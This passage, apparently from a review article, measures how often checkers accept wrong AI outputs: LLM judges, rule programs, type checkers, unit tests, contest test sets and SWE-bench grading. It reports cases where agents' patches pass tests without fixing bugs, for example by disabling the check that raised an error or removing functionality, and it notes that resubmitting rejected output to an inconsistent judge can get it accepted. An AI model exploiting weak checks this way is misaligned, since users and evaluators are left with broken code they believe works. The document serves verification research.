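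The validator had the correct tool results and the judges didn't, so the experiment doesn't show that language models are unable to spot a wrong argument. A fairer test would also give the judges the expected value.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to such a test in *Judges Follow the Reference*. They studied five open-weight language models with up to 27 billion parameters and two specialised scoring models, all judging one argument at a time. In one experiment with four of these judges, the correct value was somewhere in a long tool result and a wrong value was always visible. The judges scored the correct value above the wrong one 92% to nearly 100% of the time when their input included the correct value, and 40% to 49% of the time when the software had cut the text off before that value. Guessing would give 50%.

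A separate model then wrote the judges a note stating the expected value, based on the full history but without seeing the value under test. With these notes, the judges ranked values correctly 98% to almost 100% of the time, even when the original source was cut.

But the judges also tended to rely on the note even when it was wrong. When Ma and colleagues replaced the value in the note with a wrong one, acceptance of correct arguments fell by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks, and acceptance of wrong arguments rose by 20 to 58 points. Judges of this kind are fairly good at comparing a value with a stated one but much less reliable at working out what the value should be. Ma and colleagues did not test the strongest general-purpose models, which may do better.

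### When the answer file is wrong

Gurram's benchmark also came with stored specifications of the correct calls, which a rule program could have used directly. Of the 945 specifications that Gurram could verify, 360 (38%) contradicted the request. The program that generated the tasks had often drawn random values twice, once for the request and once for the specification, so a user might ask for a five-day forecast while the specification expected three days. Scoring by the stored specifications would have cut the measured accuracy on normal runs from 46.8% to 27.5%.

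Gurram's validator avoids the problem by reading the required arguments from the request. This works because the requests come from 38 templates, each with its own parser. People don't write requests from templates, so a validator for a real product would need another way to extract what they want. That might well be a language model, which would make its own errors.

Other benchmarks have similar faults. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 agent runs on four tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5%. The disagreement rate was highest, at 30.5%, on a benchmark with an LLM judge. But it was 20.0% on BFCL, which uses rules, and 13.5% on another benchmark with an LLM judge, so the rule programs were not consistently better. (The benchmarks have different tasks, and one of them was tested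 with a different agent.)

In one case, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708. The rule program failed the agent because it looked for "1628" in the reply, a total that included the cancelled flights.

In one false positive, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the customer to a human without starting a return. The rule program passed the run because the database matched its expected final state, which was also unchanged, and the scoring criteria did not require a return. Gurram's first condition, that the required calls were run, would catch this kind of error if the specification included the return.

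### Planted defects in argument graphs

In Gurram's experiment, the language models lacked the information they needed. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) chose errors that are visible in the output itself, so a rule program and a language model could both find them.

An argument graph represents reasoning as statements joined by links that show what supports or attacks what. Researchers use language models to build such graphs from ordinary text, usually with a second model as reviewer. Bąba and Chudziak took graphs that people had already drawn for 112 short texts, converted them to a common schema, and planted one defect at a time to make 404 defective graphs.

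Their rule program checks the schema, follows the links, and confirms that each statement appears in the source text. The language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reviewed every graph three times using instructions based on a published reviewer agent.

| Planted defect | Defective graphs | Model objected at least once in three runs | Model objected in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required field is missing | 111 | 96% | 93% |
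| Two items have the same identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| A link points to an item that doesn't exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Statements support each other in a circle | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The rule program was guaranteed to find all 404 defects because Bąba and Chudziak wrote it to detect exactly these four classes. The language model also did well and rarely missed even circular support, which can only be found by following a chain of links. However, the graphs had only three to ten nodes, and other research has found that language models get worse at such tasks as graphs grow.

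The model did less well on the 112 correct graphs, objecting to the structure of 11 of them, a false negative rate of 9.8%. It had particular trouble with exceptions, which are premises that block an argument if true. It sometimes treated them as support, although the prompt explained the convention. The rule program raised no objections and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with 2.8 seconds for the model.

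The base rate matters here too. Suppose 5 in 100 generated graphs have a structural defect and the model catches all of them. It would also reject about 9 of the 95 sound graphs, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be mistaken. If the software sends every rejected graph back for revision, the generator would mostly revise sound graphs and might introduce errors into them.

### Different verdicts on the same input

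On seven of the correct graphs (6.2%), the model's verdict changed between the three runs, although the input was identical. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Bąba and Chudziak used 0.1, so some variation was possible.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 16 judges repeat comparisons of two answers at temperature 0. On a scale where 1 means a judge always agrees with itself, the judges averaged 0.943 on one benchmark and 0.911 on a harder one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 50 comparisons for each of 29 pairs of similarly good answers. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's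 own majority verdict. Some probably differed because Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers.

Inconsistent grading is a problem when software retries, because a generator that resubmits the same rejected output may get it accepted on the second or third attempt, whether or not it is correct. Inconsistency also makes scores hard to compare. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one LLM-judged benchmark 23 times with the same agent and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour also varied between runs, so the judge accounts for only part of the spread.

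However, a checker can be consistent without being accurate. The rule that looks for "1628" will give the same wrong verdict every time. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself, but it also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges they tested for it.

### A field with no list of values

Bąba and Chudziak also had Gemini generate graph data for the same 112 texts, and the rule program missed errors in that data. The schema lists the permitted values for three of the fields, including the type of each statement, and the model never used a value outside those lists.

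A fourth field names the argument scheme, the kind of reasoning an argument uses. The schema accepted any text there, with only an informal instruction to use the philosopher Douglas Walton's taxonomy. In 24 of the 112 graphs (21%), at least one argument had a label that isn't in the taxonomy. One was "undercutter_argument", which is a type of attack in a different system. The rule program accepted all these labels because it had no list to check them against.

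Bąba and Chudziak argue that the model reviewer couldn't have caught them either, since nobody had given it a criterion, but that is less certain. They describe running only the rule program on these graphs. In the main experiment, the researchers filled in the argument schemes mechanically, and most of the reviewer's 218 objections to those schemes were right. A reviewer that can object to an unsuitable scheme might also object to one that doesn't exist.

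An easy fix is to add Walton's list to the schema, which would let the rule program reject any label not on the list. Deciding whether a listed label suits the argument would still require reading the text.

### Which properties each can decide

The two experiments suggest that a rule program is a better choice than a language model when somebody can state the property exactly and supply the data to test it.

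| Property | Rule program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields, types and permitted values | Exact, if the schema declares them | Finds most missing fields but also rejects some correct outputs |
| Duplicate identifiers, broken links and circular support | Exact | Nearly as good on small graphs, but slower and less consistent |
| Arguments match the request | Exact for templated requests with a correct parser | Useful if its input states the right value |
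| Values in the answer come from the right tool result | Reliable if the software can log or recompute the result | Poor when it sees only the answer and a description of the task |
| An argument scheme suits the text | Cannot decide | Can judge, with an error rate that neither experiment measured |

Bąba and Chudziak would add a third checker between the two, a solver that uses the graph's formal logic to determine whether its main claim survives the attacks on it, but they have not yet built it. They tested the rest on one collection of texts with one reviewer model, so the 9.8% and 6.2% may not hold for other models or larger graphs.

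Vaghasiya and colleagues tried a similar division on tool calls. In their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, rules first check whether the required changes happened, and an LLM judge then assesses only qualities such as communication. The judge cannot overrule a failed rule. Experts reviewed 420 runs by six models and disagreed with 19 verdicts, all of them rejections of successful runs. The benchmark accepted none of the 55 runs that the experts considered failures, but with so few failures, that result is still compatible with an FPR of up to about 5%.

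## Short programs: type checkers and unit tests

A check on code can run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. The following TypeScript function (TypeScript is a version of JavaScript with types) should return the median of a list of numbers.

```
function median(values: number[]): number {
  const sorted = [...values].sort((a, b) => a - b);
  return sorted[Math.floor(sorted.length / 2)];
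}
```

The first line declares that the function takes a list of numbers and returns a number. The second sorts a copy of the list, and the third returns the middle element. For 3, 1, 2, the function correctly returns 2. For 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3, but the median is 2.5, the mean of the two middle values.

A compiler, which translates the program into a form that can run, starts by parsing it and stops if a bracket is missing. Its type checker then works out the type of every expression and compares it with the type that the context requires. It would reject the misspelling "sorted.lenght", since lists have no such property, and returning the whole sorted list from a function declared to return a number. But it accepts the faulty median because 3 is a number, and it would also accept a function that always returned 0.

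A unit test runs the function on one input and compares the result with an expected one. The function fails a test with the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the expected result 2.5, but passes three tests with lists of odd length. Each test checks the exact value returned for one input, while the type checker checks only the type of value returned, but does so for every input.

Type checkers also reject some code that works. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a loop that counts down to find a number's largest divisor other than itself. For any whole number above 1, the loop finds an answer by the time it reaches 1. The compiler can't determine this, so it rejects the function for having no return value after the loop.

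### Enforcing types during generation

Constrained decoding can enforce types as well as JSON schemas. Each time the model proposes a token, software by Mündler and colleagues checks whether the unfinished program can still be completed with correct types. In one case, a model had started to pass a number to a function that requires text, and without the constraint its code would not have compiled. The software searched for operations that convert a number to text, found ".toString()", and allowed only continuations that led to text.

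The experiments covered six open-weight models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with tests. About 94% of the compilation errors were type errors, so enforcing syntax alone would have helped little. Enforcing types cut compilation errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, counting both new functions and translations from Python. The number of programs that passed the tests rose much less in relative terms, by 3.5% for new functions and 5.0% for translations. For example, Qwen2.5 32B went from 79.6% to 81.8% on new HumanEval functions.

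The gain is small mainly because most wrong programs compile. Without enforcement, about 130 of Qwen's 636 HumanEval programs failed the tests, but only 17 failed to compile. With the tests as ground truth, the compiler's false positive rate was therefore about 87%. For Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, the rate was about 77%.

Making a program compile doesn't make it correct either. Across both collections, enforcement made 21 of Qwen's new functions compile, and 15 of them passed the tests. For Gemma 2 2B, the published pass rates imply that about 15 of 99 passed. The rest were wrong programs that the compiler used to reject and now accepts, as happened with malformed JSON in Ray's study.

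### When the type constraint is incomplete

Mündler and colleagues applied their constraint only to programs that had failed to compile, because their software covers only part of TypeScript. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues applied the constraint to every program. Code written without it passed significantly more tests in 22 of 24 comparisons. At the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

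The constraint is incomplete, meaning that it rejects some valid programs. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the constraint would have rejected 982 of them. One of the 982 counts even and odd palindromes and calls "isPalindrome" before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the constraint doesn't. With the constraint on, the model could not finish the name after writing "is", so it wrote "isNaN", a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

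To measure how much completeness matters, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple configuration file format for which they could build a complete constraint. The constraint improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they removed features from it one by one, correctness fell by up to 97% compared with the complete version. The 97% is the worst case for a deliberately damaged constraint and isn't typical of type checking. The two studies are compatible, because a constraint on types helps if it permits everything the compiler permits, or if the software uses it only after an ordinary attempt has failed.

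### Compiler feedback

A developer can avoid the problem by checking the code with the real compiler and showing the model the error messages. Coding agents usually do this once a file is finished. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does it while the model is still writing. The software fills the gaps in the unfinished program with placeholders that fit any type, so that an ordinary compiler can read it. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could repair, the model receives the message and starts again. In half of the cases, the message came within three lines of the error, compared with 89 lines when the compiler ran only on finished files.

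Seven models were tested on Rust, a language with strict rules about memory. On average, 65.9% of outputs had compilation errors when the models got no feedback, 20.7% when they got feedback on finished files, and 13.1% when they got feedback while writing. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on translating C libraries into Rust. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, with the unit tests as ground truth.

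| Claude Opus 4.8, C to Rust | Fail to compile | Pass the tests | Wrong outputs that compile (FPR) | Wrong share of outputs that compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 51.8% | 32.0% | 24% | 34% |
| Feedback on finished files | 7.5% | 61.0% | 81% | 34% |
| Feedback during writing | 2.6% | 62.3% | 93% | 36% |

Without feedback, the compiler rejects three quarters of the wrong translations. After feedback, it rejects almost none of the remaining wrong ones, because the model has already fixed the errors that a compiler can find. Feedback nearly doubles the share of correct translations, but a successful compilation is no better evidence of correctness than before, and about a third of the translations that compile are still wrong.

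### How tests sample behaviour

Since nobody can run a function on every possible list, a test suite is a sample of inputs. Suppose a fault shows up on a share *f* of inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently and at random. The fault survives if none of them triggers it:

probability of survival = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of inputs trigger a fault, 10 tests will miss it with probability 0.90 and 300 tests with probability 0.05. If only 0.1% of inputs trigger it, 300 tests will miss it with probability 0.74, and it takes about 3,000 tests to reduce that to 0.05.

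Real faults and tests don't follow this formula closely. The median function fails on every even-length list whose two middle values differ. If half of all random lists are like that, ten random tests have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the fault. Three handwritten tests will always miss it if they all use odd-length lists.

The value of *f* also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. Suppose the function handled even lengths correctly but called `sort` without a comparison function. JavaScript would then sort the numbers as text and put 10 before 9. The code would still pass the type checker and a million random tests with numbers from 0 to 9, because those numbers have the same order whether sorted as text or as numbers.

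Tests also overlap, so a large suite may catch little more than a small one. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, generated an average of 764 tests for each HumanEval problem, then looked for the smallest subset that ran the same branches of the code and caught the same artificial bugs and the same wrong programs by other models. About 16 tests per problem were nearly as effective as the full set.

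Some faults are almost impossible to find at random but easy to trigger on purpose. For example, some contest programs compare long strings by comparing a short number, called a hash, calculated from each. Two different strings very rarely have the same hash, so random tests almost never expose the weakness. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a program and constructs inputs to break it. Only about 0.4% of the programs used such hashes, but the system broke all of them by calculating different strings with the same hash.

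The system was tested on programs that had passed a benchmark's own tests but failed the contest's official ones. Using DeepSeek V3.2, it found a counterexample for 64.8% of them when the model reasoned first and 23.8% when it didn't. The system's misses show that a counterexample can be hard to find even when one exists.

### Oracles and special checkers

A test also needs an expected result, and the source of that result is called the test oracle. A person can work out the median of four numbers by hand. Liu and colleagues had hundreds of generated tests per problem, so they ran a reference solution and the program under test on the same inputs and compared the outputs, a method known as differential testing.

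Errors in the oracle then become errors in the tests. If the reference solution for the median also returned the upper of the two middle values, every generated test would accept the faulty function, and tests with even-length lists would reject correct ones. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong, and Gupta and Joshi put the share at 11%.

The inputs must also be valid. An empty list has no median, so the reference solution's output for it is meaningless as an expected result. For each problem, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions that valid inputs must meet, and discarded generated inputs that didn't meet them.

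Comparing a program's output with a stored answer works only if there is a single right answer. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of topological sorting, which means ordering tasks so that each comes after the tasks it depends on. A set of *n* tasks can have up to *n*! valid orders (3.6 million for ten tasks), and a test with one stored order would reject all the others. Such a problem needs a special checker, a small program that reads the input and the output and verifies that the order respects every dependency.

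How many answers are right depends on the task description. Python's standard library has a function, `median_high`, that deliberately returns the larger of the two middle values, so it gives 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4. The faulty function would be correct if the task asked for that value.

Special checkers also contain errors. Shi and colleagues have a language model try to fool each checker with wrong outputs that look right and correct outputs in an unusual form, then repair the checker. On 1,000 contest problems with special checkers, the repairs raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 82.1% to 84.0% and the share of correct programs accepted from 95.5% to 96.6%.

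### HumanEval and MBPP with more tests

In 2023, researchers were comparing language models on HumanEval, which has 164 problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. That year, Liu and colleagues published EvalPlus, which raised the average about 80-fold. ChatGPT wrote the first additional inputs, and a program produced more by changing them slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.

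One HumanEval problem is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted the common elements but then converted them to a set, which has no guaranteed order in Python. The solution passed the original tests because small sets of small numbers often happen to come out sorted. A new test with 6, 8 and 1 in both lists exposed the fault, since Python orders that set as 8, 1, 6.

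The extra tests lowered pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes, across 26 models. The largest drop was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on *k*. The ranking also changed, with two open-weight models that had seemed no better than ChatGPT now scoring above it. These models are long out of date, but later audits use the same method and often the same extra tests.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) audited MBPP by comparing its original tests, which average 3.1 per problem, with an average of 105.4 extra tests per problem from the EvalPlus project. Gupta and Joshi's figure of 15.3% for short programming problems comes from this audit and describes samples from an untrained base model. That figure would be the original tests' false positive rate if the extra tests were always right.

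Programs that pass the original tests but fail extra ones are not all wrong, because some of the disagreements come from the tests. Zhang examined 2,821 such programs from the training of a small Qwen model and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. For two other model families, the figures were 45.37% and 62.78%. Zhang did not confirm that the remaining programs in any of the three groups were wrong. The EvalPlus project's records include wrong reference solutions and wrong tests for individual MBPP problems.

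If the same 47.57% applied to the base model's samples, the original tests' false positive rate would be about 8% instead of 15%. The estimate is rough because many of the 2,821 programs answer the same few problems. Allowing for that, the 95% interval for the share that was really wrong is 36% to 61%.

Because the tests are deterministic, Zhang points out, these errors are persistent and not random noise. (What this does to a model that learns from the test results is a separate question.)

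### Contest problems

Programming contests have harder problems, and their websites record which submissions were correct. They rarely publish the official tests, so researchers have to make their own. CodeContests, a widely used collection, got many of its tests by randomly altering existing inputs. But contest inputs often have to meet complicated conditions. The input to a topological sorting problem, for example, must not contain a circular dependency, and a random change can easily create one.

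Wang and colleagues found that only 67.1% of the CodeContests inputs were valid. They ran the tests on 1.72 million submissions already known to be correct or wrong. For over 4,000 of about 10,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions, because of invalid inputs and missing special checkers. For their replacement, CodeContests+, a language model wrote one program for each problem to generate inputs and another to check that they were valid. With 25 tests per problem instead of 101, CodeContests+ had over 80% more problems whose tests reliably accepted correct submissions and rejected wrong ones.

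Shi and colleagues compared the test sets on 2,000 of these problems after removing invalid inputs from all the sets. They used their repaired special checkers throughout. The last row of the table adds the inputs their system built to break particular programs.

| Valid tests only | One right output: TPR | One right output: FPR | Special checker: TPR | Special checker: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
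| CodeContests | 99.0% | 23.7% | 84.7% | 22.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 96.0% | 14.3% | 96.6% | 16.0% |
| CodeContests+ with constructed inputs | 95.9% | 3.7% | 96.4% | 4.0% |

The valid tests in CodeContests accept nearly a quarter of wrong solutions. At the error rates for problems with one right output, if a model solved one problem in ten, about 68% of its accepted programs would be wrong. The last row probably overstates how well the tests would do on new programs, because the system built its inputs to defeat wrong submissions from the same collection.

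*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports very different figures for the original CodeContests, with a false positive rate of only 7.7% but a false negative rate of 46.3%, measured on 195,988 submissions to 7,538 problems. The invalid inputs probably explain much of the difference. They can make any program crash or give a meaningless result, so tests that use them reject wrong programs along with correct ones. Removing them raises the false positive rate but improves the test set. Youden's J is 0.46 in the *AutoCode* figures and 0.75 for the cleaned tests on problems with one right output.

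But invalid inputs can't explain every rejection of a correct program. Nearly all the inputs in CodeContests+ are valid, yet the *AutoCode* study found that it rejects 31.6% of correct submissions, compared with about 4% in the table. The studies used different samples of problems, and Shi and colleagues tested only C++ programs, with the same compiler set-up as the contest site Codeforces. The 24% figure therefore applies to a cleaned version of the tests under those conditions. The original set accepts fewer wrong programs and rejects far more correct ones.

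Strong models submit fewer wrong programs, so weak tests distort their scores less. When Shi and colleagues added their constructed inputs, DeepSeek V3.2's pass rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its accepted programs were wrong. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, the rate fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its accepted programs were wrong. Both percentages of wrong programs are minimums because the new inputs don't expose every fault.

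## Repository patches: wrong fixes that pass the tests

A repository holds all the code of a software project, and a patch is a set of edits to that code. Patches are harder to check than short functions, because an edit in one file can break code in another. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it fixes the bug without causing new ones. A plausible but incorrect patch is a false positive for the tests.

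### Repair programs before language models

Automatic bug repair is older than language models. GenProg, the best-known early system, starts with a program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of a bug. It edits the code in many ways and keeps any version that passes all the tests. In 2012, its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs.

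In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues reran the tests on patches from GenProg and two similar systems, then determined whether each patch that passed was correct.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |
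| Wrong share of plausible patches | 95% | 91% | 89% |
| Plausible patches that only remove functionality | 104 | 37 | 22 |

GenProg accepted 304 patches that did not even pass the tests, because the software running the tests misread the results. For example, GenProg ran PHP's test script, which is written in PHP, on the patched version of the language. A bad patch could crash the script or make it report success, and GenProg counted either as a pass. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without an error code and did not check the image it produced.

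The 110 plausible patches passed properly, but 104 of them only removed functionality. Removing code passes the tests when one test triggers a bug in a feature and no other test needs that feature. In libtiff, one test exposed a false alarm from a faulty integer overflow check, but no test required the check to detect a real overflow. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that lets a remote attacker run their own code.

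Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. They also reran GenProg with repaired scripts and new tests that exposed its wrong patches. GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and none after they added two more tests. The stronger tests removed the false positives, but GenProg was probably never able to generate correct patches for most of these bugs.

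Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured how rare correct patches are among plausible ones. They ran two newer systems, SPR and Prophet, for up to 12 hours on each of 24 bugs known to have a correct patch within reach of at least one version of the search. With its standard settings, SPR found 2,558 plausible patches for programs other than PHP, of which 8 were correct, and 197 for PHP, of which 15 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests; no other program has more than 773.

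The base rate problem from the invoice example is extreme here. For programs other than PHP, SPR had about 46,000 patch templates to try per bug on average, and usually at most one led to a correct patch. If tests rejected 99% of 46,000 wrong candidates, 460 would still pass.

Prophet did worse when it searched more widely. The largest search raised the number of bugs with a correct patch among the candidates from 19 to 24, but the number for which the first patch to pass the tests was correct fell from 15 to 6. Prophet spent longer on testing, and it more often found a wrong patch that passed the tests before reaching the correct one.

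### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench tests whether language models can fix problems in real software. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on an issue (a written problem report) and the pull request that resolved it. The developers' fix is the reference patch. An agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch without seeing the tests used to grade it, whereas GenProg could keep trying until the tests passed.

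Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, describe the two lists of tests that decide the grade:

- **FAIL_TO_PASS** tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
- **PASS_TO_PASS** tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that the patch doesn't break existing behaviour.

A patch succeeds only if every test on both lists passes. But Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. If a patch breaks something that another test file covers, the grade doesn't show it.

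The two commonly used subsets are SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500. OpenAI selected the Verified tasks in 2024 with the help of 93 software developers, removing tasks with vague descriptions and tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue. These faults make tests reject good patches, so the screening did not target tests that accept bad ones.

### A wrong patch in SymPy

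One of the Verified tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy users can switch off automatic evaluation, which leaves expressions as written. According to the issue, creating the point (1, 2) with evaluation off causes an error about imaginary coordinates, although both coordinates are real. The error depends on this condition:

```
if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
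```

The function `im` gives the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation on, `im(1)` is 0, which Python treats as false, so there is no error. With evaluation off, `im(1)` stays an expression, which Python treats as true, so SymPy handles every number as imaginary.

The reference patch replaces `im(a)` with a test that is true only if the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. An agent called CodeStory put the whole check inside `if evaluate:`, so SymPy skips the check when evaluation is off.

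| Coordinates | Evaluation | Original code | Reference patch | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | On | Creates the point | Creates the point | Creates the point |
| Real | Off | Error (the reported bug) | Creates the point | Creates the point |
| Imaginary | On | Error | Error | Error |
| Imaginary | Off | Error | Error | Creates an invalid point |

The two patches differ only in the last row, and no benchmark test covers that case. One extra test, which creates a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off, exposes the fault. CodeStory's patch has the same flaw as the libtiff patches, since it stops a false error by disabling the check that raises it.

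The tests for a task from seaborn, a plotting library, have a similar gap. The task is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data, and the tests use data with values missing from both x and y. An IBM agent's patch drops the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if their lengths differ. It passes the tests but fails if only x has a missing value.

### PatchDiff: comparing patches with the developers' own

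Wang and colleagues examined the 877 passing patches that three agents produced for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests except those that check only coding style. Sixty-eight patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. One of these patches changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data, and Django's existing decoder could not read the result.

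They then built PatchDiff, which has GPT-4o-mini write tests that pass with either the generated patch or the reference patch and fail with the other. It found that 260 of the 877 generated patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference. Wu and colleagues calculate that only 45 of these were among the 68 that had failed the projects' own tests, so the two methods mostly find different patches.

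Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 to be wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Half of the 22 had passed all the project's tests. Most of the uncertain cases depended on details that the issue doesn't mention. For example, one issue is about an error when saving a figure in Matplotlib, another plotting library. With the generated patch, saving works, but a reloaded figure has lost its link to the canvas it was drawn on. The reference patch keeps the link, but the issue doesn't specify whether a fix should.

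From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about 6 points. The estimate counts every uncertain patch as correct, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. Neither figure includes any wrong patches that both methods missed.

These figures also give a rough false positive rate for the benchmark's tests. The three agents made 1,500 attempts, and 623 did not pass. If all 623 were wrong, the tests accepted about 13% of wrong attempts on the lower estimate and 30% on the higher one.

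### UTBoost and SWE-ABS: adding tests

UTBoost has GPT-4o write extra tests for a task and checks whether a generated patch and the reference patch give different results on any of them. Two of the researchers then review each difference to decide whether the original tests were too weak. They found weak tests in 23 of the 300 Lite tasks and 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. On these tasks, 170 of the 599 passing patches for Lite (28.4%) and 92 of the 584 for Verified (15.7%) were wrong. These percentages cover only the tasks found to have weak tests, so they are not error rates for the whole benchmark.

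Yu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench sometimes misread its own test results, much as GenProg had. The program that extracts test names and results from a log couldn't handle entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Correcting the program showed that 64 patches for Lite and 79 for Verified had wrongly passed.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for Verified more systematically, mainly using GPT-5. The method has two stages:

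1. The model writes new tests for the issue. The software then finds lines of code that are connected to the patch but that no test runs, and the model writes tests for those too.
2. The model alters the reference patch to create faulty versions that still pass. Three models vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference. The model then writes tests that reject the faulty versions, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent one.

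Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on all 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents at the top of the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), including at least one on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 (1.0%) of the same patches.

If the new tests are the ground truth and every attempt that failed the original tests was wrong, the original tests accepted about 36% of wrong attempts. That is higher than either estimate based on PatchDiff, although the share of passing patches that were wrong lies between the two PatchDiff figures of 11% and 31%. One likely reason is that these agents were stronger and made fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of their wrong patches were ones that weak tests miss.

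Most of the effect came from the first new tests for the issue, which lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points on their own. Adding tests for lines that no test had run increased the average drop only to 11.3 points, while adding tests aimed at the faulty versions increased it to 14.6. A test can run a faulty line and still pass if it doesn't check the value that the fault changes.

The new tests rejected between 16% and 21% of the passing patches from each of the top five agents on Verified, and the top-ranked agent had the highest share rejected. With contest problems, by contrast, the stronger model had a much smaller share of wrong programs among those that passed. Harder tasks don't guarantee better tests. The best agent had solved only 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, but on a sample of 150 of its tasks, the new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

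| Check | Passing patches examined | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All of the projects' own tests | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| PatchDiff, with manual inspection | 877 | 11.0% (estimate) |
| UTBoost, Lite tasks with weak tests | 599 | 170 (28.4%) |
| UTBoost, Verified tasks with weak tests | 584 | 92 (15.7%) |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

### Correct patches that stronger tests reject

As Wu and colleagues note, running more tests on a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that the new tests are better, because they may also reject correct patches. This is a particular risk when a model writes the tests while it can see the reference patch, since the tests may check details that a good patch could handle differently, such as the exact wording of an error message.

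The SWE-ABS researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found this fault in the tests for 53 tasks. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the main results. Even if every rejection on those 53 tasks was a mistake, that leaves 1,683 patches rejected on the other tasks, or 15.2% of the total.

Yu and colleagues report a false negative rate of 10.6% (53 out of 500), but this is a share of tasks, not of correct patches. Nobody has measured how many correct patches the revised tests reject. The researchers classified 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They assigned every patch to a category of error, so they didn't estimate how many were valid alternative fixes.

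Some rejections are debatable. One Django task is to pass a database password through an environment variable, which must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original tests use only text passwords, and 25 patches that leave out the conversion pass them. All 25 fail a new test that uses a number as the password. Whether they are wrong depends on whether a numerical password is a legitimate setting. The developers' conversion suggests that it is, but this isn't stated in the issue.

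In an older study of Java repairs, which Wu and colleagues discuss, generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 were wrong and the other six had been flagged by mistake. Some of these mistakes came from invalid inputs, and others from peculiarities of the reference patch.

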